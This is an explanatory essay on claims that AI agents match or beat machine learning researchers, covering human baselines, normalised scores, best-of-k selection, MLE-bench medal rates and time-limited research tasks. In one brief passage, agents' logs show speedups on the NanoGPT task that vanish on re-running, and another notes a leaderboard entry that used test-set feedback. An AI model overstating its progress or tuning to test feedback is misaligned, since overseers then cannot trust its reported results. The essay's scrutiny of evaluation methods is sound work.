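# Do AI agents match or beat machine learning researchers? The claims checked against their human baselines

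## What a claim to match human researchers compares

Machine learning researchers design, train and test the models behind modern artificial intelligence. Much of their work is trial and error. A researcher changes something in a model or its training data, tests the change on expensive chips for hours or days, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Since 2024, AI companies, universities and independent evaluators have been testing whether AI systems can do this work, and many now report that the systems match or beat people at some part of it. Forecasters care about the answer because AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors.

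The systems under test are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can write code, run it and act on the results. The program that gives the model its tools, prompts and limits is called a scaffold. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

One recent claim comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who had models direct experiments on eight machine learning problems and set the same problems to 24 human experts. They report that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, exceeds the experts. On the quality of the final result, two numbers stand behind that: 1.14 for Opus 5.5 and 1.00 for the humans. (They also give a compute multiplier of 2.30, meaning the computing time the human baseline needed to reach a score, divided by the time the agent needed to reach the same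 score.)

The human score is 1.00 by definition. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem, out of three on average, and scaled the scores so that this attempt counts as 1. Had they used the typical expert instead, Opus 5.5 would have scored above 1.14 for the same work. The human score in such a comparison is called the human baseline, and readers need to know how it was set to judge the claim.

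### Where a human score comes from

The most direct method is a trial, in which evaluators recruit people, called baseliners, to attempt the same task as the agent. A trial gives evaluators control over nearly everything, but it is expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of one human attempt at $9,123, most of it salary.

Past records cost almost nothing by comparison. Thousands of people have entered contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and their scores are already on the leaderboards. Researchers also publish their best results on standard problems. An evaluator can compare an agent's score with either without recruiting anyone. But leaderboards generally don't show how long competitors worked or what help they had. Old tasks also carry a risk of contamination, which means that a model's training data may include a task's solution or material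 close to it, whereas the original competitors had no winning solution to read beforehand.

Some comparisons use a duration as the human figure. Evaluators estimate how long a person would need for each task and then see how long the tasks can get before the agent starts to fail. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of this kind, collected 733 human attempts at problems, of which 495 succeeded, and used only the successful attempts as timings. On hard problems this probably makes the human time too short, since the people who succeed tend to be the ones who find the problem easy. This would understate the agent's ability, because its successes would count as successes on shorter tasks than they really were.

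### The five comparison conditions

Five things about a comparison can move the human score, whichever way the evaluators obtained it.

- Who the humans were. A specialist in the exact problem raises the score, and a capable person from a neighbouring field lowers it, though an evaluator may call both of them experts.
- Their time. A short time budget (the working time allowed for an attempt, or for several attempts added together) lowers the score, because a person may need hours just to read into the problem, and a long one raises it.
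- Their incentives. A flat fee gives people little reason to push on after a decent first result, while a bonus, a prize or a public ranking does.
- Their tools. People score lower without the software, chips and reference material they use at work, and higher with an AI assistant at their side.
- The scoring. Strict automatic checks can cost a person points for a file in the wrong format, and reporting only the best person raises the human score above what most of the group achieved.

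Whether the human experts may use AI tools determines which question a comparison answers. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which is the right rule for testing whether a model beats an unaided person. But a laboratory deciding whom to put on a project needs to compare the agent with researchers who use AI all day. For that comparison, a ban on AI tools biases the result in the agent's favour.

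*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, makes the general point that unfair conditions can distort a human baseline. Evaluators worry about getting the full ability out of a model, with better prompts, more tools and more attempts. The same worry applies to people. If the baseliners had too little time, poor tools or no reason to try, the baseline is artificially low and the model looks stronger than it is.

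A difference in scoring alone can change how a model compares with human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe an example from biology, a test of finding what went wrong in a virology experiment. The human experts had to mark every correct answer, while Google DeepMind ran its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on an easier version with a single correct answer to pick. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one. The two versions also had slightly different question sets, so the format may not explain all of the fifteen-point difference, but a gap of that size is enough to turn a loss to the experts into a win.

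Unequal conditions can also put the machine at a disadvantage. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on Firestone, a researcher on human-machine comparison, who distinguished performance, which a test records, from competence, the underlying ability. Differences in how a task is presented to people and machines can change performance without changing competence. A model may be able to solve a problem but fail because of some extra demand in the test. So an unequal condition can count as a reason to doubt a result only once we know whether it favored the agent or the humans.

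### Normalised scores

Machine learning tasks come in all sorts of units. One task may report accuracy in percent, another the error of a language model, where lower is better, and nobody can average the two as they stand. Evaluators therefore rescale each score between a weak starting solution and a human reference:

normalised score = (score − start) / (human − start)

The starting point scores 0 and the human scores 1. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. If the error is 4.0 at the starting point, 3.4 for the human and 3.3 for the agent, the agent's normalised score is −0.7 divided by −0.6, or about 1.17.

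Whether an agent matches human researchers depends on which human it is compared with. In an invented example, the starting solution scores 20 points and five people score 35, 45, 50, 60 and 80. An agent that scores 65 beats four of them but not the best.

| Human reference | Its score | Agent's normalised score | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | 50 | (65 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 1.50 | Agent well ahead |
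| Best person | 80 | (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75 | Agent behind |

The agent did the same work in both rows, and both numbers are correct. Saying that the agent finished ahead of four people out of five is more informative than either number.

The choice of starting solution also affects the agent's score, though it gets less attention. If the evaluator in this example had chosen a worse starting solution, one that scores 0, the agent's score against the best person would rise from 0.75 to 0.81. With a starting solution that scores 50, it would fall to 0.50. A weak start moves everyone's scores closer to 1, so an agent some way behind the best human can look nearly level. The choice of start is a smaller problem than the choice of human because it cannot turn a loss into a win on any single task.

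The choice of average can also change the result. Suppose an agent has normalised scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on four tasks. The ordinary mean is 1.13, above the human level, although the agent scored below that level on three of the four tasks. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 0.78. Jaffe and Sherburn use the geometric mean across tasks, which makes their result less sensitive to a single very high score. Within each task, they take the ordinary mean of the runs and count any run that ends below the starting score as 0, which slightly reduces the effect of the agent's worst runs.

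The "best human per task" baseline can also combine different people's scores. The person with the best score on one task may know little about the next, and possibly no single researcher could match all the best scores. This baseline favours the humans, because beating a different specialist on every task is harder than beating any one person.

### Best-of-k

Agents are often cheap enough to run many times, so an evaluator can have an agent make k independent attempts and count only the best. This method is called best-of-k.

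The arithmetic behind it is short. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, where success might mean beating the human score. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with chance (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

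The scoring method can decide whether the human or the agent wins. In an invented example, a human expert always scores 60 on a task, while an agent scores 75 in one attempt out of five and 40 in the other four. The agent loses if its average of 47 is compared with the expert's 60, but it can win with a 75 if it gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of beating the expert | Average of the agent's best score |
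|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 47.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 60.7 |
| 8 | 83% | 69.1 |

At four attempts the agent draws level with the expert, and at eight it is comfortably ahead.

Reporting the best of eight attempts can be fair, because a laboratory that wants one good solution and can run eight attempts does get the best of them if it knows which one to keep. When Jaffe and Sherburn test best-of-k, they keep the run with the best score on a validation set, which the agent may look at while it works. They then report that run's score on separate test data. An evaluator who picks the winner by its test score credits the agent with a choice that nobody could have made in practice. The best-of-k formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent misreads the task in the same way each time, eight attempts are worth hardly more than one.

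The other problem is that the humans seldom get k attempts. Suppose an agent and a group of people have the same distribution of scores, with no ties. If the agent gets k attempts and the people get m in total, each of the k + m attempts is equally likely to score highest, so the agent wins with probability k / (k + m). With eight attempts against one person's single attempt, the agent wins 89% of the time despite equal ability.

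Taking the best of several attempts can also favor the humans. The main *TasteVal* comparison averages the models' runs but uses the best of about three human attempts. An agent as good as those experts would beat the best of three in only one run out of four. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to justify their choice between an average and a maximum, and to report human performance by the same measures as the model's. Doing so would resolve most of these cases.

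### What evaluators leave out

Readers can correct for a condition only if someone reported it. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined the sources behind claims that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. They found gaps in the reporting of how many people took part, how they were recruited, how much their scores varied and exactly what task they did. In another case, a claim that a program exceeded human performance at classifying images was based on a single human annotator. These are examples, and the paper does not establish how common the fault is.

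McCaslin and colleagues call small samples a frequent problem in machine learning baselines, citing Wei and colleagues' 2025 work on human baselines among others. They also cite that work for the complaint that reports may describe a model as above the human average without defining which humans. They recommend a power calculation, which estimates in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

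The 24 experts in *TasteVal* come to three per problem. For a rough comparison from medicine, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of models for cancer care, found that each model was compared with 12 clinicians on average, with a range of 1 to 109. Cost explains much of why *TasteVal* used so few people. At $9,123 an attempt, having 12 people attempt each of the eight problems would cost about $876,000.

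A small sample makes every human figure noisy, and it also lowers the best human score on average. If skill in a profession were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of three people chosen at random would score 75 on average, and the best of twelve about 92. An agent can therefore more easily score "better than the best human" when the evaluators recruited fewer people. The median does not rise in this way as the group grows.

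The STREAM standard sets out what a report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for tests of chemical and biological danger, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they think it would extend fairly easily to tests of AI self-improvement. As a minimum, a report with a human baseline gives the number of participants and their qualifications, summary statistics for their performance, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit it adds:

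- how the evaluators recruited the participants, with any likely bias in the sample
- the uncertainty in the human scores
- any important difference between the human test and the AI test
- what motivated the participants to do well, and how much time they actually spent on a typical question.

The report itself must include all of this, even if another paper already does. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a report that honestly describes a badly unequal comparison can still get full marks.

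Cowley and colleagues focus more on running the comparison well. They want evaluators to allow for human limits such as fatigue and memory, give people and machines matching trials, and follow the usual practice in psychology experiments of running a pilot study and using participants from outside the research team.

Reporting fell short of this in 2025. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from that spring, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against STREAM. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Google DeepMind's report left out the human scores on the virology test, which the other two included. Three reports on one subject are weak evidence about the industry, and STREAM was published after them. But they show that a company can leave a human score out of its model report even when that score has already been published.

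### Four verdicts

Once the conditions are on the table, a claim that an agent matches or beats human researchers can come out in four ways.

The claim holds if the agent is still ahead after correcting for every condition that favoured it. If the result is sound for the people, time budget and kind of task tested, but the claim is worded more broadly, a narrower version holds. For example, "better than researchers" may have to become "better than the median of five engineers who had one day each", which can still be a remarkable finding.

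A comparison is inconclusive if an unreported condition could reverse the result, or if the uncertainty in the scores covers both outcomes. Reed and colleagues found an example of the second problem when they added published human scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six biology and chemistry tests. The model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. It would be premature to conclude whether the model is better than the experts on those last three.

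A claim fails when the same data, compared on fairer terms, put the humans ahead. An unfair comparison alone doesn't make the claim false. If an agent wins although the humans had more time and better tools, the inequality strengthens the claim. If an agent's best of eight attempts beats people who had one attempt each, its lead may disappear once both sides get the same number of attempts. Calling the claim false requires calculating the result on those equal terms.

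## Kaggle medals: comparing agents with past competitors

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* to compare agents with past Kaggle competitors. They collected 75 finished competitions and wrote a program that grades an agent as if it had entered each one at the time. Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals to the top of each leaderboard, and MLE-bench credits an agent with a medal if its score would have earned one. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), which describes one of the many agents tested this way, warns that reaching a medal threshold on the benchmark is different from winning a medal in a live competition.

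### How an agent wins a medal

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started from 5,673 completed competitions. They dropped the ones that Kaggle's users had organised, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 22 of these as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take more than ten.

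For each competition, the agent gets the original description and the data. In the standard setup, it has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip (GPU). It has to train a model and use it to produce a file of predictions. It is not allowed to write in predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. While it works, it can check whether its file has the right format, but it doesn't learn its score. The grading program then scores the final file and finds where it would have placed on the old leaderboard.

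Kaggle often keeps the correct answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues had to build new test sets for many competitions, usually by setting aside 10% of the public training data. In those competitions, the agent's score and the human scores it is compared with therefore come from different examples.

The medal cut-offs follow Kaggle's own rules and depend on how many teams entered.

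| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

The standard for a bronze medal depends on how many teams enter the competition. Finishing just above the middle is enough when there are 90 teams, but an entry has to beat 90% of the field when there are 2,000.

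In one of the easier competitions, for example, the task was to spot cacti in aerial photographs. The original competitors had 17,500 labelled photographs for training, and Kaggle tested their programs on 4,000 others. Chan and colleagues split the 17,500 in the same proportion, giving the agent about 14,200 for training and 3,300 for testing. The score measures how reliably a program ranks photographs with a cactus above those without one, and a perfect score is 1.0.

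According to *MLE-World* (2026), 150 teams achieved a perfect score, and a score of 0.99996 would rank at the 87.7th percentile. Those figures imply a field of about 1,220 teams, of which, by the table, roughly 122 should get at least bronze, 61 at least silver and 12 gold. But more teams tied for first place than there are medals, so all three cut-offs are exactly 1.0. *MLZero* (2025) lists the same cut-offs and gives a median score of 0.9991. An agent therefore needs a perfect score to win any medal, which would be gold, and one that scores 0.99996 gets none despite beating about 88% of the field.

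Most competitions have more sensible cut-offs than this, but medals and average rank can still favour different agents. On 17 competitions in *MLE-World*, one method won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%) but finished about ten percentile points lower on average. One extra gold in a single run moved a method's gold rate by two points. The study therefore bases its conclusions on average percentile and gives medal rates only for comparison with other work. Percentiles would also make claims about people easier to check, since a percentile is the share of entrants the agent beat.

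### Results from 2024 to 2026

When the benchmark launched in 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. The scaffold made a big difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose scaffolds. Those two often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution.

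Scores have since risen a long way. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a medal rate of 43.56% for a system from Baidu. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported 65.3% in half the standard time, averaged over three runs. Its agent won medals in 80.3% of the low-complexity competitions and 46.7% of the high-complexity ones. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) then reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours for a system from Google and Johns Hopkins University.

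| Agent | Model | Hours | Runs | Above median | Any medal | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 | 16 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| FM Agent (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 3 | 51.6% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| MLEvolve (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 3 | 76.0% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Pro² Agent (2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 1 | 84.0% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| Pro² Agent (2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 1 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 25.3% |

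Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the full benchmark. It comes from a single run, and the gain from the extra 24 hours is four medals, so that gain could be partly luck. MLEvolve also won gold more often. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party registry, lists 77.78% for Disarray, an agent that combines four models. Chen and colleagues don't list Disarray in their table, which leaves out entries that used feedback from the test set. 76.0% is the safer figure to quote without a first-hand account of how Disarray got its score.

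Differences of a few points between agents don't mean much, because developers run the benchmark in different ways. *Praxist* (2026) keeps its own results apart from the public leaderboard for this reason. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, the developers could see the grades between rounds and changed their system in response. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals in 77.3% of the 22 low-complexity competitions for a system that stored skills over several phases of work, but 40.9% for the same system in a single pass from a cold start. Either figure might be a fair comparison with a person, since people also learn from earlier contests, but the higher one greatly overstates what the agent can do in one attempt.

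Repeated attempts help less than the single-attempt medal rate suggests. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have produced at least one medal in 77% of them. It managed this in only 34.1%, so its medals must have been concentrated in a minority of competitions that suited it. *ScienceFlow* (2026) shows a similar pattern at a much higher medal rate. Its agent averaged 70.2% per run, according to Chen and colleagues' table, and counting the best of three runs raised this only to 72.0%, so it seems to fail on much the same competitions each time.

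### What a typical entrant would score

There is no human medal rate to compare these numbers with, because no person or team has entered all 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues point out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Those nine chose their competitions and built up their medals over years, and the count leaves out every contest they entered without winning a medal. Comparing agents with them may therefore make 76.0%, or 57 medals out of 75, look more extraordinary than it is.

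The cut-off rules allow a rough baseline. Suppose we pick one team at random from each of the 75 leaderboards. Ignoring ties, these teams would beat the median half the time. They would win a medal 10% of the time in the largest competitions and up to 40% in the smaller ones, so their medal rate over the whole benchmark would be between 10% and 40%.

The launch result was unimpressive by this standard. O1-preview's medal rate of 16.9% lies inside the range for a random team, and it beat the median in only 29.4% of competitions, while a random team would do so in about half. Its results were low partly because 17% of its attempts produced no valid submission, which would have kept a human team off the leaderboard. The 2026 agents MLEvolve and Pro² Agent beat the median in 76% and 84% of competitions, and their medal rates are far above the range for a random team.

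### FM Agent and "the majority of researchers"

Li and colleagues went beyond reporting a medal rate. They wrote that FM Agent's medals suggest it can "exceed the capabilities of the majority of human machine learning researchers", though they limited this to specific, complex tasks. They also cited the fact that it beat the median entry in 51.56% of competitions as evidence of strong performance against people.

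A team drawn at random would score 50% on that measure. FM Agent beat the median about as often, so the figure is not evidence that it was better than most entrants across the benchmark.

The medals are better evidence. FM Agent's medal rate of 43.56% is above the top of the range for a random team, and its gold rate of 22.67% is even more impressive. Its results were uneven, though. It won a medal about 84% of the time when it beat the median, but it didn't reach the median in nearly half the competitions.

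Limiting the claim to "specific" tasks makes it easier to defend but much less informative. Any agent that wins gold in a competition has beaten most of its entrants, and one can always pick out those competitions afterwards. The claim is also about machine learning researchers, but the comparison was with Kaggle entrants. Anyone can enter Kaggle, and Li and colleagues did not measure how researchers would do on these tasks. The results support the narrower claim that FM Agent placed near the top of the old leaderboard in a substantial minority of past competitions.

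The choice of competitions can also make an agent look better against humans. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, said in 2024 that its agent beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at that time would have beaten the median competitor in only about 10% of the contests in their own set. They concluded that Weco AI had picked easier competitions.

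### Agent K and the Grandmaster title

In 2024 Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues presented Agent K, a system that reads a Kaggle competition's web page, builds models and submits predictions without human help. The paper's original title, as cited in *Aviary* (2024), included the claim that language models "achieve Kaggle grandmaster level", the site's highest rank. The current title, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), no longer mentions the rank.

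The main problem with the original wording is that it counts gold medals, which are a poor measure of skill when an agent can attempt dozens of old competitions. Chan and colleagues note that a Grandmaster needs five golds and that o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. By that count, o1-preview would hold Kaggle's top rank despite failing to beat the median in 70% of competitions. Chan and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they warn that some of their competitions never awarded medals on Kaggle, that they changed the data and grading slightly, and that the agent often had newer technology than the people it was compared with.

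Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties. Because competitions vary widely in difficulty, they rated each one by the average skill rating of its medal winners. They also list the absence of recent featured competitions (Kaggle's flagship contests) as a limitation, and say that Agent K would need substantial improvements to handle the less conventional problems Kaggle now sets. Human Grandmasters face those problems under a deadline and against other competitors. Agent K's results are evidence that it did well on a range of traditional competitions, but they are inconclusive about whether it would be competitive with Grandmasters in current ones.

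### Unequal conditions

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. Some of the differences favor the agents, and others favor the past competitors.

Each row on a Kaggle leaderboard is a team, which may be one student or several experienced professionals, and MLE-bench doesn't record who was on it. Anyone can enter, which probably lowers the median and makes it easier for an agent to beat. Open entry affects the gold cut-off much less, because casual entrants rarely set it.

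Human competitors often had weeks or months, while an agent in the standard setup has a day. Nobody knows how many hours the competitors worked, but many must have entered in their spare time, so the gap in working hours is smaller than the gap in calendar time. More time does help agents. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. But current agents win many of their medals quickly. The agent in *ScienceFlow* had a medal-winning result in 35 of the 75 competitions within four hours.

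The competitors also had good reason to try hard. Prizes across the 75 competitions totaled $1,948,016, an average of about $26,000 per competition. The money probably motivated teams near the top of the leaderboard more than those in the middle, since a team in 600th place had little chance of winning any. Gold medals are therefore stronger evidence about the agents than median scores.

Human competitors also had the advantage of more feedback. Kaggle often lets a team submit up to five times a day and see a score on part of the test data each time. An agent that follows the MLE-bench rules only finds out whether its submission file is valid.

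Agents have better software than past competitors had, and this may be the largest difference between them. One of the 75 competitions, from 2013, asked entrants to identify birds from sound recordings. An agent today can use more than a decade of later progress in audio recognition. MLEvolve also starts with a library of suitable models for each type of task, which Du and colleagues compiled partly from competition platforms. Chan and colleagues rated how difficult each competition would be for an engineer working today, but the medals still depend on the old leaderboard scores.

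The effect of hardware is harder to judge. Kaggle offered free use of a GPU with 16 GB of memory, and many competitors had their own machines. Chan and colleagues used a GPU with 24 GB, and later developers have used much faster chips. When Chan and colleagues took the GPU away from GPT-4o, or gave it a second one, its medal rate barely changed. They checked several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. An agent that plans its computing better might gain more from extra hardware.

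The new test sets add uncertainty in both directions. An agent is at a disadvantage because it has fewer examples to learn from than the original competitors did. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The one for the bird competition has only about 64 recordings, and *MLZero* reports a gap of 0.008 between the median and the bronze cut-off there, on a scale that ends at 1. The one for a competition on images of kidney tissue has three samples. Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored about the same on the old and new data, and they expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average". That is reasonable for a medal rate over 75 competitions, but I would put little weight on any single medal.

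### Have the models seen the answers?

Contamination is a particular risk here, because winning teams often publish their code or explain their approach on Kaggle's forums.

Chan and colleagues tested whether the agent scored higher on competitions its model had seen in training. They measured how well GPT-4o's underlying model predicted the text of each competition's web page and its five most popular discussion posts, usually written by the winners. A model tends to predict text better if it saw that text in training. They found no correlation between how well the model predicted the text and the agent's scores. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals. They also compared the agents' medal-winning code with the top public solutions for each competition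 and found no plagiarism.

These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o but much less so about later models. GPT-4o won so few medals that contamination could not have inflated its results much. Disguising a competition's description leaves the data the same, so a model could still recognise the problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reuse a winner's general strategy without copying any code, which is hard to detect, and make no guarantees about future models.

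The risk has probably grown since 2024, because the competitions are the same and developers have started to publish their agents' work on them. Chen and colleagues, for example, took the full record of a rival agent's attempts from its public repository. Some agents also search the web during the task, including Pro² Agent, which looks for the best current methods before it builds a solution. Engineers ordinarily do this too, but the search results need careful filtering when the winning solutions are online.

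Nobody can tell how much these advantages contribute to the 76% medal rate without having people attempt the same competitions with today's software and a day to work. It still seems safe to say that the best current agents usually outscore the median past entrant on these 75 competitions. MLE-bench can't show whether they would do as well on a new competition against people with the same tools.

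### The best entrant as the bar

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It uses seven research competitions from machine learning conferences, where success should require a new method. The best agent, Google's gemini-exp-1206 running in the MLAB scaffold, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the organisers' starting solution and the top human entry.

Even that average depends heavily on one task. The agent scored 43.1 on predicting rainfall from satellite data, and its mean over the other six was only 3.7. It did worse than the starting solution on two of the seven. Each score was the best of eight attempts, which helps the agent. Zhang and colleagues gave another agent, based on GPT-4o, ideas from top entrants and published papers. Its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5, so a lack of good ideas can't have been its only problem.

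Comparing 9.3% with 76.0% doesn't show how much harder research is than engineering, because the two tests set different bars and used different models. The bar is a medal in one test and parity with the winner in the other. Zhang and colleagues tested systems from around the start of 2025. They also used MLAB, the scaffold that did worst in Chan and colleagues' comparison, with a limit of five hours per attempt on most tasks. A current agent with a better scaffold would probably score higher.

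More recent evidence suggests that some gap remains. *MLS-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents usually fail to match the strongest human methods when asked to invent a new algorithm, even when given working code for existing methods. They do better at tuning and refining those methods, which is also much of what it takes to win a Kaggle medal.

### People who win with agents

A live competition would avoid many of the problems with old leaderboards, because everyone has the same deadline and test data, and there are no winning solutions to remember. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), by Chris Deotte, describes a first-place finish in one held in March 2026. Entrants had to predict which customers would leave a telephone company.

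Deotte used the language models GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, each producing a model, and the winning entry combined 150 of those models. But Deotte guided the work throughout. He had the agents follow a procedure that Kaggle Grandmasters had already worked out: study the data, build simple models, improve the inputs, then combine the best results. He calls it a "human-in-the-loop workflow" and writes that the agents "helped secure" first place. An AI-generated summary at the top of the same page credits the agents with the win and doesn't mention Deotte.

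The win is good evidence that an expert with agents can beat a field of human competitors, some of whom may have been using agents themselves. We can't tell from it how Deotte or the agents would have placed alone. He suggests that the agents mainly added speed, because writing the code for each experiment used to limit how many a competitor could try.

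## Research engineering under a clock: how the time limit and the cost decide the winner

Kaggle leaderboards don't show how long the competitors worked. Evaluators who recruit their own people for a human baseline can set a time limit and check scores throughout. They can then plot the scores of agents and people over time to see who is ahead at each point.

The best-known result of this kind comes from RE-Bench, which METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published in 2024. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes it as seven complex AI research tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR's researchers have since said that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating research papers, shows the same reversal. The same attempts can therefore support both the claim that agents beat experts and the claim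 that experts beat agents, so either claim means little without a time limit.

### Why the curves cross

People start slowly because they have to learn the problem before they can improve anything. One frequent contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, most of it spent learning the code and the submission process. His latest took about ten minutes, though he called that unrepresentative. An agent can read the same material in minutes and submit code that runs soon afterwards.

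Agents then tend to level off. Jaffe and Sherburn found that older models such as OpenAI's o1 often struggled to improve much on their first solution and typically just kept adjusting its settings. METR attributes the leveling off to agents being able to find only some kinds of improvement. An agent finds those quickly, and after that more time helps little, while a person can still find others. This would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

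In the following invented example, an agent and a person work on the same task. Results are normalised so that the starting solution scores 0 and the person's final result scores 1.

| Working time | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 hours | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 8 hours | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 16 hours | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 32 hours | 0.62 | 1.00 |

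With a 2-hour limit, the agent scores 4.5 times as high as the expert, but with a 32-hour limit, the expert scores 1.6 times as high as the agent. Ratios exaggerate an early lead. At one hour, the ratio is infinite because the expert is still reading and has scored nothing.

Another problem with taking the two-hour score from a 32-hour attempt is that it favours the agent. A person who knows she has 32 hours may spend the first few preparing. With a two-hour deadline, she would skip most of that and submit something crude. Her score two hours into the long attempt therefore understates what she could do in two hours. Evaluators can avoid this by giving different people different deadlines, but they then need more baseliners.

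The right time limit depends on how the comparison will be used. A laboratory that wants a quick improvement to a training script cares about results in the first two hours. Forecasters who want to know whether agents could carry out research projects lasting weeks need results at the longest time limits, and even 32 hours is short for that.

### One long run or many short ones

A 32-hour budget allows either one long run or sixteen two-hour runs, of which the evaluator keeps the best. Suppose that one in eight of the example agent's two-hour runs scores 0.80 and the others score 0.40, which gives the average of 0.45 in the table above.

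| Total time | Agent, one long run | Agent, best of the two-hour runs | Person, one long attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.45 | 0.45 (1 run) | 0.10 |
| 8 hours | 0.60 | 0.57 (4 runs) | 0.60 |
| 16 hours | 0.62 | 0.66 (8 runs) | 0.85 |
| 32 hours | 0.62 | 0.75 (16 runs) | 1.00 |

At 8 hours, the agent does slightly better with one long run than with several short ones. By 32 hours, the short runs score much higher because the long run has levelled off. They still score below the person, and adding more would not change that, since no short run scores above 0.80.

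Splitting the time this way would greatly lower the human score. Sixteen people with two hours each would spend most of their time reading, and the best of them might score 0.2. Giving both sides sixteen short attempts would therefore favor the agent, even though the conditions are identical. It would be fairer to let each side divide the same total time as it likes.

Keeping the best of many attempts also rewards luck when scores are noisy. METR ran into this when it tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the same program's training time varies slightly from run to run. The logs for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting code when METR re-ran them. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, enough that some will look fast by chance. METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times before counting it.

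### Cost as the budget

Hours are a poor measure of how much work an agent does, because an evaluator can run many copies at once and one agent may use far more computing per hour than another. Monetary cost puts agents and people on the same scale. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord makes the related criticism that charts of the length of tasks agents can complete leave out what the agents' work costs.

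Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If that's right, a laboratory that spends more on agents will solve many problems cheaply, but after that, further spending will solve few of the rest.

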